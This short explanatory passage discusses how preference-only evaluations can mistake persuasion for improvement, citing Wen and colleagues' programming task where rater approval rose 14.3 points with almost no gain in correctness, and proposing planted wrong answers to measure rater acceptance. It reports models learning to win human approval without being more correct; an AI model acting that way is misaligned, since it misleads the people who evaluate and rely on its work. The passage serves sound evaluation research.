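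Even in a large blind study, researchers can mistake persuasion for improvement if they record only which answer people prefer. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points with almost no gain in correctness. Researchers could include answers they know to be wrong, then measure how often raters accept a mistake and whether training has made that more likely.
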